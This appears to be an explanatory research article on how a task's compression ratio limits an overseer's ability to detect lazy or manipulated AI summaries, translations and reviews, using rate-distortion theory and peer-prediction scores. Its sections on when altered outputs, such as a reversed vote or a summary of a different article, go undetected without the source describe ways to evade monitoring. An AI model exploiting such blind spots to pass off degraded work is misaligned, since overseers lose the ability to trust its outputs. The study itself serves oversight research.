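# How a Task's Compression Ratio Limits Detection of Degraded AI Outputs

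## What a compression ratio measures and what an overseer can see

Language models translate, summarize and review documents for people who often cannot check the result. A writer who knows no German cannot verify a translation into German, and an editor who orders a summary to save time will not read the original. A central problem in AI oversight is how an overseer, the person or model judging the output, can tell an honest output from a lazy or doctored one. One proposal is that detection may depend on how much of its input the task discards. This is usually measured by the compression ratio, which is the length of the source (the text the output is supposed to represent) divided by the length of the output.

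A 600-word English news article might report that a town council has voted 7 to 4 to close a bridge from 3 March, that repairs will cost $12 million, that engineers found corrosion in two piers, that the detour adds nine kilometres, and that a shopkeeper fears for her trade. A German translation of about 600 words (1:1) discards the English phrasing, perhaps including a pun in the headline, but keeps every fact. Three bullet points totalling 45 words (13:1) might keep the vote, the date and the cost but drop the corrosion and the shopkeeper. In a 30-word review of the article (20:1), a reviewer might complain that the cost estimate comes from the council alone. The review discards nearly all the facts and adds the reviewer's own judgment, which a ratio of lengths doesn't measure.

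### The choice of denominator

The standard definition of compression ratio is the number of words in an article divided by the number in its summary. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) use it in *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million news articles with summaries by newsroom staff. The articles average 658.6 words and the summaries 26.7, a ratio of roughly 25:1. Grusky and colleagues regard higher compression as harder for the summarizer, who has to pick out the critical parts more precisely. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) divides the document's length by that of the reference summary (a trusted summary, usually written by a human). It measures length in sentences or in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, and treats a higher ratio as a larger loss of information.

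The reference summary and the summary a model writes can differ greatly in length. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) used 500 articles from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard summarization dataset. The articles averaged 619.3 words and the reference summaries 43.3. The paper lists the ratio as 13.8:1, though dividing the two averages gives 14.3:1. When told to summarize faithfully in three or four one-sentence bullets, the model wrote 105.7 words on average, a ratio of about 6:1. When asked for three bullets of at most five words each, it averaged 15.2 words, or about 41:1.

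So one set of articles has a ratio of 6, 14 or 41. The reference length describes the task and doesn't depend on the model, so it is the natural choice for a hypothesis about tasks. But the resulting ratio for a dataset can be wrong by a factor of two or more for the outputs an overseer actually judged. The definition of the ratio also varies. *WikiHow* (2018), a paper on summaries of how-to articles, compares average sentence lengths, which gives CNN/Daily Mail a ratio of 1.44, about the same as translation has under the usual definition. Ratios from different papers should not be plotted on the same axis until someone has checked how each was calculated.

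### Words are not bits

A length ratio is meant to stand in for information, which is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A language model gives a way to count the bits in text. If the model assigns a word probability p, the word carries −log₂ p bits, so a word with a one-in-eight chance carries three. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) applies this count to translations of the same sentences, assuming that a sentence and its translation contain, in principle, the same information.

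Most text carries far fewer bits than its letters could. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character for printed English, against the 4.8 that 27 equally likely symbols would allow. The paper's own measurement on 925 fiction stories is about 3.7 bits per token, which agrees with Shannon's estimate at three to four characters per token. The figure is lower for children's stories and higher for poetry. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) also found that poems carry more bits per character than web text or Wikipedia. In web text, the number of bits per character was still falling after some 10,000 characters of context. The end of a long article carries fewer bits per character than its beginning because the reader already knows what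 the article is about. A short summary read on its own lacks that context, so a summary that compresses its source 13:1 in words probably compresses it somewhat less than 13:1 in bits.

Even a correct count of bits would miss the point slightly. What matters to an overseer is how many of the output's bits are about the source, a quantity called the rate. Filler costs words and adds nothing to the rate. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) has a direct illustration, from a set-up in which one model condenses documents and another answers questions from the condensed text. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, instructions to be more concise cut the number of tokens but left both the accuracy of the answers and the estimated information about the source largely unchanged. That is a single dataset with one family of condensing models, but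 it is enough to show that the length ratio can rise while the rate stands still. (The rate-distortion function, the fewest bits that keep errors below a chosen limit, gives this a precise form.)

### Degraded outputs and the overseers who must catch them

A faithful output does the task in good faith, with content that the source supports. Degraded outputs are either low-effort or manipulated. A low-effort summary of the bridge article might read: "Officials made a decision about local infrastructure. Residents have mixed views. More details are expected." All of this could be true, but it would also fit many other articles. A manipulated summary might match the faithful one word for word, except that it changes the council's vote to 9 to 2. The two summaries would then have the same length and the same compression ratio.

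Robertson and Koyejo produced both kinds by prompting one model in about thirty ways per task. One prompt asked for a summary with subtly changed numbers, locations or outcomes. Another asked for hints of conspiracy that the article did not contain. They counted changes of style, such as a sensationalist or poetic summary, as good faith. They concede that some boundary cases are subjective. The fifteen-word summary, for instance, counts as low effort even if it is accurate, while a sensationalist summary counts as good faith even if it greatly exaggerates the event. Any detection figure based on these data therefore partly reflects agreement with their classification.

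How hard such outputs are to catch depends on what the overseer can access. Papers in this area often describe their setting as "without ground truth", meaning without a known correct answer or a trusted reference output. The phrase covers three quite different situations.

An overseer may have the source. An editor with the article open beside the bullets can look up the vote and find that it was 7 to 4. Checking what the bullets assert is fairly quick, but checking what they leave out means reading all 600 words and deciding which facts mattered. Robertson and Koyejo at one point say that a judge who sees the article has "access to ground truth", but the article doesn't list the three facts that belong in the bullets, and a scientific paper doesn't include a verdict on whether a reviewer's criticism is fair.

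Or the overseer may have only other outputs made from the same source. If four summaries give the vote as 7 to 4 and a fifth gives 9 to 2, the fifth looks suspicious even to someone who has never seen the article. Economists developed this idea as peer prediction, in which people are paid according to how their reports relate to one another, and the payments are set so that honesty is the best strategy. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to the evaluation and training of language models. Robertson (2026), in *Measuring Information Step-by-Step*, a set of slides on the same research, phrases the overseer's question as whether two outputs could plausibly come from the same source.

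The worst-placed overseer sees only a single output and must judge it by its tone, its internal consistency and general knowledge. Vagueness may reveal the low-effort summary, but a 9 to 2 vote reads as plausibly as a 7 to 4 vote. Without the source, this overseer also doesn't know the compression ratio.

### Four measures

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a summary comes from one of eight equally likely articles. Before reading it, the overseer has three bits of uncertainty about which article it came from. If the summary narrows the field to two equally likely articles, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. If the summary fits all eight equally well, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information measures how related the summary and the article are, not whether the summary is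 true. A summarizer that always reported the opposite of each vote described in an article would lose no information, because a reader who knew it did this could reverse the results.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions, such as those of the faithful and low-effort summaries a model might write, is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any single event. If 90% of faithful summaries and 50% of low-effort ones name a person, and no other event separates them better, the distance is 0.4. It ranges from 0, where the two kinds are indistinguishable, to 1, where they never overlap. The same arithmetic gives a score for an overseer who has to tell real pairs of outputs (one source) from shuffled pairs (two sources). Pure guessing scores 0, while an overseer who recognizes 70% of the real pairs and 63% of the shuffled ones scores 0.70 + 0.63 − 1 =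 0.33, the value Robertson uses as an illustration.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0.8 means the right order four times in five. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) links it to total variation (TV). The best possible detector that sees one text reaches

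AUC = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A distance of 0.4 therefore limits any detector to 0.82, and a distance of 0.1 limits it to 0.595. The paper is about telling human from machine writing, but the formula holds for any two kinds of text, including faithful and degraded outputs. The paper also shows that an overseer can detect degradation much more easily across many outputs than in one. With a distance of 0.1 per text, its bound guarantees a distance of at least 0.98 between batches of 1,000 independent texts. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cautions that this guarantee is useless for a single text when the distance is small, and that the calculation assumes both distributions are known. An overseer seldom knows in advance what a model's lazy or dishonest outputs look like.

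Cohen's d is the difference between two group means in units of standard deviation. If faithful outputs average 70 points, degraded ones average 60, and the standard deviation is 20, d is 0.5, which is a rather weak separation. *Investigative Interviewing Research*, a paper on telling liars from truth-tellers, reports that at this d the two groups overlap by 80.3%, and a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one only 63.8% of the time. The 63.8% agrees with a formula in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, AUC = Φ(d/√2) for normally distributed scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Robertson and Koyejo count detection as successful when d > 0.5, so a detector that barely met their threshold would put a faithful and a degraded output in the wrong order more than one time in three. When d is already large,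 increasing it improves detection very little. By the same formula, doubling d from 3 to 6 raises AUC only from 0.98 to almost exactly 1.

### The hypothesis in its competing forms

The simplest hypothesis is that detection gets steadily worse as compression rises, and Robertson and Koyejo predicted this linear decline before they ran their study. An overseer can check a translation by comparing each sentence with its counterpart in the source. But a summary can legitimately omit many different details, so an improper omission is harder to spot. Two honest summaries of one article may also share few details for an overseer to compare.

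Robertson and Koyejo, by contrast, reported that detection works best at intermediate compression ratios. Their explanation is that a task like translation leaves so little freedom that good and bad outputs resemble one another, while at very high compression, outputs vary so much for reasons unrelated to quality that the bad ones no longer stand out.

The compression ratio may not help predict detection once the type of task is known. Translations have a ratio near 1:1, the peer reviews in Robertson and Koyejo's data are at about 20:1, and summaries fall in between. If translation and peer review are hard to police for reasons unrelated to compression, detection plotted against compression will peak in the middle even though compression didn't cause the pattern. Testing this requires holding the task fixed and varying the length, for example by having the same articles summarized in 200,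 50 and 10 words. If detection stayed the same across lengths, that would mean the ratio was only a proxy for the task. The result could also differ between an overseer who has the article and one who has only other summaries of it.

Robertson and Koyejo ran the first direct test in 2025, comparing ten datasets with compression ratios from 1.1:1 to 20.2:1, and published the results in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. *Implementability of Information Elicitation Mechanisms with Pre-Trained Language Models* (Robertson et al., 2024), an earlier workshop paper, covered only a simple translation task and reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR, with no tasks in the middle of the range.

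## What rate-distortion theory says about the limits of checking

A summary that leaves things out may come from a lazy summarizer or from an honest one with too little room. To tell them apart, an overseer would need to know how much an honest summarizer must lose at a given length. Rate-distortion theory, which grew out of Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and 1959, gives this minimum loss exactly for simple sources. Nobody has an exact figure for news articles, but the simple cases show which faults an overseer can hope to catch, and from what evidence.

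### The least that a code must lose

Suppose a source produces X, and a code turns X into a shorter message from which a reader reconstructs Y. The distortion d(X, Y) is a number for how badly Y represents X. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X; Y), over all rules p(y|x) for which the average of d(X, Y) is at most D.

Here I(X; Y) is mutual information, and the minimum is over every rule, random or not, that turns a source into an output while keeping the average distortion within D. We take the minimum because the goal is to use as few bits as possible. Shannon proved that codes meeting this distortion limit exist at every rate above R(D) and at no rate below it.

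Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, works through the simplest case, a sequence of coin flips in which distortion is the share of flips that the output gets wrong. For a fair coin,

R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

Here h(D) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits about whether an event of probability D occurs. Each flip starts with one bit of uncertainty. Once the reader has the output, they are unsure only whether that flip is one of the errors, which leaves at most h(D) bits. The output must therefore have supplied at least 1 − h(D) bits.

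A compression ratio of 10:1 allows a tenth of a bit per flip, so the smallest possible error rate D satisfies 1 − h(D) = 0.1. The table lists this minimum for several ratios, next to the error rate of a naive code that keeps some flips and guesses the rest.

| Compression ratio | Bits per flip | Errors, best code | Errors, naive code | Best code's margin over pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
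| 1:1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 50 points |
| 2:1 | 0.5 | 11% | 25% | 39 points |
| 10:1 | 0.1 | 32% | 45% | 18 points |
| 20:1 | 0.05 | 37% | 47.5% | 13 points |

One way to beat the naive code is to send only the majority result of every three flips and have the reader write it down three times. Six of the eight possible triples contain one flip that differs from the other two, so this code gets 6/8 × 1/3 = 25% of flips wrong. The naive code has the same error rate at a ratio of 2:1, but this code achieves it at 3:1. The best codes extend the idea to very long blocks of flips and can hold the error at 25% with only 0.189 bits per flip, a ratio of about 5:1.

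Short codes cannot reach the rate-distortion limit. Krishnamachari shows that no code that describes two coin flips with one bit can have an error rate below 25%. For a biased coin, the extra rate that a finite code needs shrinks only as the inverse square root of the block length. An article is one fairly short block, so even a perfect summarizer would probably fall somewhat short of the limit.

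### Loss, low effort and lies

At 20:1, an output with more than a third of the flips wrong may be the best anyone could produce. At 2:1, the same error rate would mean that the coder had wasted most of the available space. Loss alone is therefore not evidence of bad faith. Distortion counts against an output only when it exceeds the minimum for the space available, which puts the output above the curve. In the theory, this excess corresponds to low effort.

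The qualification about space matters because even a large loss can be the smallest possible at a low rate. If a coder sends nothing, the reader has to guess and gets half the flips wrong, which lies exactly on the curve at a rate of zero. Similarly, the vague summary of the bridge article ("Officials made a decision about local infrastructure...") loses almost everything, which is about right for the few bits it carries. It is a poor summary because it uses fifteen words, enough for a competent writer to give the vote and the date.

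Lies, by contrast, can raise the distortion without changing the rate. Reversing every flip in the output of the best 2:1 code makes 89% of the flips wrong, but the output still carries half a bit per flip about the source, just as the summarizer who always reported the opposite vote lost no information. An overseer who measures only information will miss this kind of manipulation.

The last column of the table shows that the gap between the best possible output and a worthless one shrinks from 50 points to 13 as compression rises from 1:1 to 20:1. This seems to support the simplest hypothesis, that detection gets steadily worse with compression, though the extent depends on what the overseer can see.

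### From information to detection

The link between information and detection is the data processing inequality. If someone makes Y from X, and then makes Z from Y without looking at X again, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

A copy of the coin flips with 11% errors carries half a bit per flip. If a second person copies that copy and miscopies 11% of the flips at random, the second copy is wrong on about 20% of the flips and carries 0.29 bits per flip. Likewise, a summary of a summary cannot recover anything from the article that the first summary dropped.

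The inequality also holds for total variation distance (TV). An overseer can't increase the TV between faithful and degraded outputs by scoring them, rewording them, running them through a checklist or processing them in any other way. A better method can only use more of the difference that already exists.

Robertson and Koyejo build their approach on this inequality. They score each model's output by the information it shares with other outputs from the same source. A model that alters its own honest report is processing that report, so it cannot raise its expected score. Their introduction claims that any strategic manipulation necessarily reduces mutual information, which is too strong. The information stays the same whenever the change is reversible, such as always swapping the two sides of a vote. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover models that add "shared but unhelpful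 overlap" to their outputs, since these models do more than process their own reports. The guarantee also covers only one report and altered versions of it. It doesn't rank two summaries by different writers, one of whom may simply have included more.

Distance converts into errors by a simple formula. If faithful and degraded outputs are equally common, the best possible overseer errs with probability

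(1 − TV)/2.

To see why, suppose the overseer accepts every output in some set A and rejects the rest. If P(A) is the share of faithful outputs in A and Q(A) the share of degraded ones, the overseer is right with probability ½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)), or ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)). The best choice of A makes P(A) − Q(A) equal to TV. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) uses the same formula for observers who must tell natural images from an algorithm's output. In the earlier example, 90% of faithful summaries and 50% of low-effort ones named a person, which gave a distance of 0.4. The best overseer accepts the summaries that name someone and errs 30% of the time.

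Assuming equal numbers of good and degraded summaries favors the rule. If only one summary in twenty is degraded, the same rule errs 12% of the time, mostly by rejecting good summaries, while an overseer who accepts everything errs 5% of the time.

#### Outputs alone, and outputs with their sources

The formula does not specify which distributions to compare. An overseer who sees only the output can use only the distance between the distributions of faithful and degraded outputs. An overseer who also has the source can use the distance between the corresponding distributions of source-output pairs. Discarding the source is a form of processing, so the distance between pairs is at least as large as the distance between outputs.

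The distance between faithful and degraded summaries can be far larger when each output is paired with its source than when the outputs are taken alone. Suppose half of all council votes pass and half fail. One summarizer reports each result correctly and another always reports the opposite. Both write "passed" half the time, so the distance between their outputs is 0, and an overseer who sees only the outputs can do no better than a coin toss. A more intelligent overseer would do no better, because the outputs contain no evidence of which summarizer wrote them. The distance between the source-output pairs is 1, so the best overseer who also sees the sources never errs. Degraded outputs with the same distribution as faithful ones can't be detected without the source or something else that depends on it, such as a second summary.

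Real degraded outputs rarely match that well. A hint of conspiracy changes the tone, and few faithful summaries are as vague as the three sentences about local infrastructure. An easy way to get a perfect match, however, is to submit a faithful summary of a different article. An overseer without the source would see nothing wrong with it, because it is a genuine summary. How well an overseer with the source can catch it depends on the distance between real pairs of source and summary and randomly matched ones. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies this measure to pairs of model responses, but it works equally well for a source and its output.

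For one flip of a fair coin and its reconstruction, the distance is 0.5 − D, the margin in the last column of the table. An overseer who sees a single flip beside its reconstruction and must say whether they belong together therefore errs at least 25% of the time at 1:1, 30.5% at 2:1, 40.8% at 10:1 and 43.5% at 20:1. This minimum error rate rises steadily with compression, with no peak at intermediate ratios, even though the overseer has the source.

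An overseer with a long sequence can do much better by counting disagreements. Over 1,000 flips, an honest output at 20:1 disagrees with its source about 369 times and an unrelated one about 500 times, with chance variation of roughly 16 either way. The overseer would confuse them less than once in ten thousand cases. With 20 flips at 2:1, the overseer would be wrong about 2% of the time, even if so short a code could reach the theoretical limit. The 20:1 output is easier to check despite its much higher compression ratio, because it carries 50 bits about its source and the 2:1 output carries 10. So even for coin flips, the ratio is a guide to detection only when the sources are equally long.

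A manipulated number is easier still for an overseer with the article. Someone who reads 9 to 2 in the summary and 7 to 4 in the article needs no statistics, and it makes no difference whether the summary ran to 200 words or 20. With omissions the overseer has to ask whether an honest writer might have made the same selection, and the more selections are acceptable, the more the faithful and slanted ones overlap. (A small model in which summarizers pick facts from a list, set out in the next section, puts numbers on this for overseers who compare outputs.)

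### The price of looking natural

Without the source, an overseer judges plausibility. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, worked out what plausibility costs. They add a second constraint to the rate-distortion function:

The rate-distortion-perception function, R(D, P) = min I(X; Y), gives the lowest rate at which average distortion is at most D and the distance between the distribution of outputs and that of genuine sources is at most P.

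At P = 0, nobody could tell the outputs from genuine sources by looking at the outputs alone. The work is about images, where this roughly means that a decompressed photograph looks real, whether or not it looks like the original.

Their worked example is a biased coin, which can stand for the council's votes. Suppose one vote in ten fails and a summarizer knows nothing about the vote in question. It is most accurate if it always writes "passed", which is wrong 10% of the time. But a council whose motions never fail would look odd to anyone who knew the usual rate. To match that rate, the summarizer has to report a failure at random one time in ten, which raises its error to 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The error falls linearly from 18% to 10% as the permitted distance P from the true distribution of votes grows from 0 to 0.1, and is 14% at P = 0.05. An overseer without the sources would prefer the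 summarizer that makes up failures, although the other is right more often.

The paper proves that something similar happens for almost any measure of distortion. If some outputs are better blind guesses than others, making the output look perfectly natural requires extra bits or extra distortion at some point on the curve. For squared error at a fixed rate, this can always be done without more than doubling the distortion. A fair coin requires neither, because heads and tails are equally good guesses. The best code's output can already look like fair coin flips, so the figures in the table need no correction.

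Making outputs look natural reduces accuracy most when the encoder sends few bits. Blau and Michaeli trained 98 pairs of neural networks to compress and restore images of handwritten digits, with different weights on accuracy and naturalness. At two bits per digit, the encoder can send only four different messages, and networks trained for accuracy alone produced only four different images. Networks trained to make the images look natural used random noise to produce a different, convincing digit each time, but most of these were no longer the original digit.

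The rate-distortion-perception tradeoff only partly explains fabricated detail in summaries. An overseer who rewards plausibility without seeing the source gives a summarizer a reason to add convincing specifics, and a summarizer who has only skimmed the article will have to invent them. But one who has read the whole article doesn't lack information in the same way, and can choose specifics that are both convincing and true. The mathematics also compares outputs with genuine sources, whereas a good summary doesn't look like an article and should be compared with faithful summaries. And *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) points out that measuring naturalness by a distance between distributions is a modelling assumption, widely accepted but not derived from first principles.

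### Rate-distortion curves for summaries

In ordinary compression nobody reads the compressed file. Only its size matters, and distortion compares the original with what comes out after decompression. People do read a summary, so both its length and its content count. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adapt the theory accordingly. Their rate is the length of the summary as a fraction of the length of the text, which is the inverse of the compression ratio, and their distortion compares the summary directly with the text. The summarizer rate-distortion function is

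R_S(D) = min I(S; T | length of T) / (average length of T), with average distortion at most D,

where T is the text and S the summary. They prove that no summarizer whose length is a fixed fraction R of each text can keep its average distortion within D unless R is at least R_S(D). The core of the proof is a count. A summary of a given length can take only so many forms, which limits the information it can hold. If the summarizer may also write shorter summaries than the limit allows, the bound loosens slightly.

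A toy example illustrates the bound. The source produces one of four strings with equal probability: 0000, 0001, 0011 or 0111. The permitted summaries are 0, 1, 00 and 111, and each fits one of the strings perfectly. A summarizer that always picks the perfect match has zero distortion but sometimes needs three characters to summarize four, a rate of 0.75. Identifying one of four equally likely strings takes only two bits, so the bound at zero distortion is 2/4 = 0.5. Always writing "0" conveys no information about the string and has an average distortion of 1.5 on the paper's scale.

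Arda and Yener compute the whole curve with a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard method for rate-distortion functions. It starts with arbitrary probabilities of assigning each summary to each text. It then calculates how often each summary occurs overall, and resets each text's probabilities in proportion to that frequency times a weight that falls exponentially with distortion. The algorithm repeats these two steps until the probabilities settle, which gives one point on the curve. Changing how steeply the weight falls gives other points.

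This is impractical for real articles, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ strings of just ten words, and CNN/Daily Mail has only some 300,000 articles. So the paper replaces each text with an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers from a language model that roughly captures the text's meaning. It assumes that the embeddings follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and measures distortion as the squared distance between the embeddings of the text and its summary. Under those assumptions, the curve has a formula. All three summarizers tested were above the curve on the 11,490 test articles, at target ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The two trained on CNN/Daily Mail were closer to it than the one trained on a different dataset.

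The paper takes this last result as confirmation that the distance between embeddings is a reliable measure of distortion, but three models are weak evidence for that. The approximate curve also goes to infinity as distortion approaches zero, even though copying the article achieves zero distortion at a rate of 1, so it isn't a valid lower bound at that end. The bound is also a problem for judging effort because it lets every token in the summary be as informative as a free choice from the whole vocabulary, about 15 bits for the 30,000 tokens that occur in the dataset. Zhong and colleagues measured about 3.7 bits per token in ordinary stories. If summaries are similar, the bound is several times too low, and an honest, competent summary could lie far above it. Manipulation may also be hard to detect, since changing "7 to 4" to "9 to 2" would probably move a summary's embedding very little.

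#### Distortion as unanswered questions

Claypoole, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory*, represent a document as a set of questions it can answer. A summary's distortion is the share of those questions it gets wrong or leaves unanswered, and its rate is its length in words. They have a summarizer write at several lengths and plot an "operational" curve of the lowest distortion it achieved at each length or below. The curve does not establish the lowest distortion that any method could achieve.

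*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) adds an ideal curve. It breaks the document into assertions, each of which answers one question, and counts the words needed to state each. The ideal summary for answering k questions contains the k shortest assertions. For example, if the five facts in the bridge article took 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 words, answering three of the five questions would need at least 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 words. The curve flattens as it should, because each further fact takes more words than the last. It isn't a strict limit, because a good writer can use fewer words by putting two facts into one sentence. It also favours short facts over important ones. The paper partly corrects for this by sorting questions into levels, from the main points down to details, and drawing a curve for each level.

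They tested the method on passages of about 5,000 tokens each from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, various models wrote summaries of increasing length, and GPT-4.1-mini tried to answer the questions from each summary. Small models such as GPT-5-nano did about as well as large ones on summaries under about 300 words. As the summaries grew, larger models generally made better use of the extra words, while small models gained little beyond about 500 words. At the usual three-quarters of a word per token, 300 words is a compression ratio of about 12:1 and 500 words about 7:1.

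As we would expect from the coin table, good and mediocre summarizers produce summaries of similar quality when compression is heavy, and differ only when there is more room. The evidence is modest, because a weaker model doing its best isn't the same as a lazy or dishonest one, the curves come from example passages, and GPT-4.1-mini was both the examiner and one of the models tested. Some curves also rose where they should have fallen, with longer summaries leading to more wrong answers. Gong and colleagues suggest that contradictions or invented statements in the longer summaries may have caused the extra errors.

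Of the two approaches, asking questions is much closer to what an overseer needs. A question about the vote would expose the change from 7–4 to 9–2, and the vague summary would fail nearly every question. But someone has to write the questions from the source, so the method doesn't help an overseer who has only the output.

### Why the theory gives no detection curve

R(D) describes the best possible code for a source whose statistics are known. Detection depends on how far degraded outputs differ from faithful ones, and R(D) doesn't restrict what degraded outputs look like. At any compression ratio, they could be impossible to catch without the source or obvious to anyone, depending on how careful the manipulator is. For example, if passed and failed votes are equally common and otherwise look alike, an overseer without the source can't detect that the council summarizer has reversed every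 result, whether the output is a headline or a full-length translation.

To get from compression to detection, one has to fix the fault, the overseer's access and the length of the source. With unrelated outputs, a source in hand and a single coin flip, detection declines steadily. With the same fault and a thousand flips, it is close to perfect at every ratio in the table. With an altered number and the article available, the ratio hardly matters. (A rate-distortion bound on factual recall, in *The Cost of Compression*, by Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), concerns how much a model can store in its memory, and has no bearing on how much a task discards.)

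None of these cases produces the peak at intermediate compression that Robertson and Koyejo reported, though rate-distortion theory doesn't rule one out. They attribute the peak to too little variety among translations and too much among reviews. That is a claim about how models and reviewers write, and it can't be derived from R(D).

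## Checking outputs against one another when the source is missing

An overseer without the bridge article can still notice when one summary's vote count disagrees with the others. Peer comparison turns this check into a score that rises as an output shares more with other outputs from the same source. How compression affects the score depends on the way honest writers choose what to keep and on what the overseer asks about each pair of outputs.

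### What two outputs can share

Suppose two writers produce outputs Y₁ and Y₂ from a source X without seeing each other's work. For anyone who already knows X, reading Y₁ then gives no further help in predicting Y₂. Under this condition, the data processing inequality gives

I(Y₁; Y₂) ≤ I(X; Y₁) and I(Y₁; Y₂) ≤ I(X; Y₂).

Two outputs can't share more information than either carries about the source. If an overseer finds that they share five bits, each must carry at least five bits about the source article, which the overseer can conclude without having seen it. But two outputs that share no information may both be uninformative, or they may be good accounts of different parts of a long document.

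*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) uses noisy copies of a single bit to show how much information is lost by comparing outputs with each other instead of with the source. If two independent copies of a fair coin flip each have an 11% chance of error, each carries half a bit about the flip, but they share only 0.29 bits, the same amount that a copy of a copy retains. At the error rates of the best 10:1 and 20:1 codes, each copy carries 0.1 and 0.05 bits respectively, but two copies share only 0.013 and 0.003 bits. At these low rates, halving what each copy carries cuts what they share to about a quarter. A peer output therefore loses value as a substitute for the source much faster than the outputs lose information.

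This calculation assumes independent errors. Two copies of a summarizer that always gives the same output for the same source share everything that either of them carries. And if the writers have something in common besides the source, the bound loosens to

I(Y₁; Y₂) ≤ I(X; Y₁) + I(Y₁; Y₂ | X),

where the last term is the information they share beyond the source. A writer who copies a colleague's invented detail increases this term. A standard opening line that appears in every output doesn't, because it is just as common in outputs from other sources.

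### Three scores for a pair of outputs

The log-probability score starts from a way of writing mutual information as a drop in uncertainty, I(Y₁; Y₂) = H(Y₂) − H(Y₂ | Y₁). A language model can estimate both terms. The overseer has the model compute the probability of Y₂ on its own, and then again with Y₁ in the prompt. The score is

log P(Y₂ | Y₁) − log P(Y₂).

If the second summary costs the model 120 bits on its own and 90 bits after the first summary, the score is 30 bits.

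An imperfect model overestimates both terms on average, and the errors may not cancel. If the true values were 105 and 85 bits, the summaries would share 20 bits, not 30. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proposed this estimator in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* and point out that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The estimator also requires token probabilities, which some model providers don't offer.

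*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the generative peer prediction mechanism (GPPM), which leaves out the baseline. Its score is log P(Y₂ | Y₁), or −90 bits in the example. Leaving out the baseline doesn't change the ranking of two writers scored against the same peer, because the baseline is the same for both. It does matter across different peers, because a long or unusual peer text takes more bits to encode regardless of what the writer did.

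Lu and colleagues also prove that a careful, honest reader outscores a careless one by at least I(Y₁; Y₂ | L) − ε on average, where L is what the careless reader would have noticed. They assume that the peer has read carefully and reports honestly, and that the model's predictions are accurate to within a small error ε. Under these assumptions, careful reading raises the score only to the extent that another careful reader finds the same things. As a sanity check, Lu and colleagues deleted every other sentence from restaurant reviews and conference reviews, and the scores fell.

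The same-source test needs no probabilities. Robertson and Koyejo show a language model, called the critic, two outputs and ask whether they come from the same source. The score, TPR + TNR − 1, measures how well the critic tells real pairs from shuffled ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real pairs it recognizes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of shuffled pairs it rejects.

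This score is the difference between the rates of yes answers for real and shuffled pairs, so it is a lower bound on the total variation distance between their distributions. Apart from sampling error, a poor critic can only lower the score.

Shuffled pairs keep vague outputs from scoring well. The summary that mentions "a decision about local infrastructure" might get a yes in 60 of 100 real pairs. But if it also gets a yes in 50 of 100 shuffled pairs with summaries of other local news, its score is only 0.60 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.10.

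A fixed critic can also catch some manipulation that leaves mutual information unchanged. Robertson considers two workers who see the same fair bit, one of whom always reports the opposite. If the critic answers yes when the reports agree, the test gives two honest workers 0.5 and this pair −0.5. A critic free to choose the best rule for this pair would answer yes when the reports disagree, and the score would return to 0.5. A model that looks for matching details is closer to the fixed critic, so it may notice a reversed report that a perfect measurement of mutual information would miss.

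### Writers who choose different facts

A simple mathematical model shows how compression affects these comparisons. A source contains n facts, and each output has room for ten, so the compression ratio is n:10 if all facts take equal space. Honest writers choose their ten at random and independently of one another. A dishonest writer chooses five real facts at random and invents five that nobody else would think of. The overseer compares one output with one honest peer and recognizes every shared fact, however the writers phrase it. Outputs from different sources share no facts.

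Each of an honest writer's ten facts has a 10/n chance of appearing in the peer's output, so two honest outputs share 100/n facts on average. The variance of that number is

10 × (10/n) × (1 − 10/n) × (n − 10)/(n − 1).

On average, the dishonest writer shares half as many facts with the peer as the honest writer does. The table shows this shortfall in standard deviations of the honest count. Its last two columns give the chance that an output shares at least one fact with the peer.

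| Compression ratio | Facts shared, honest | Facts shared, half invented | Shortfall in standard deviations | Any fact shared, honest | Any fact shared, half invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1:1 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 2:1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 100% | 98% |
| 10:1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 67% | 42% |
| 20:1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 41% | 23% |

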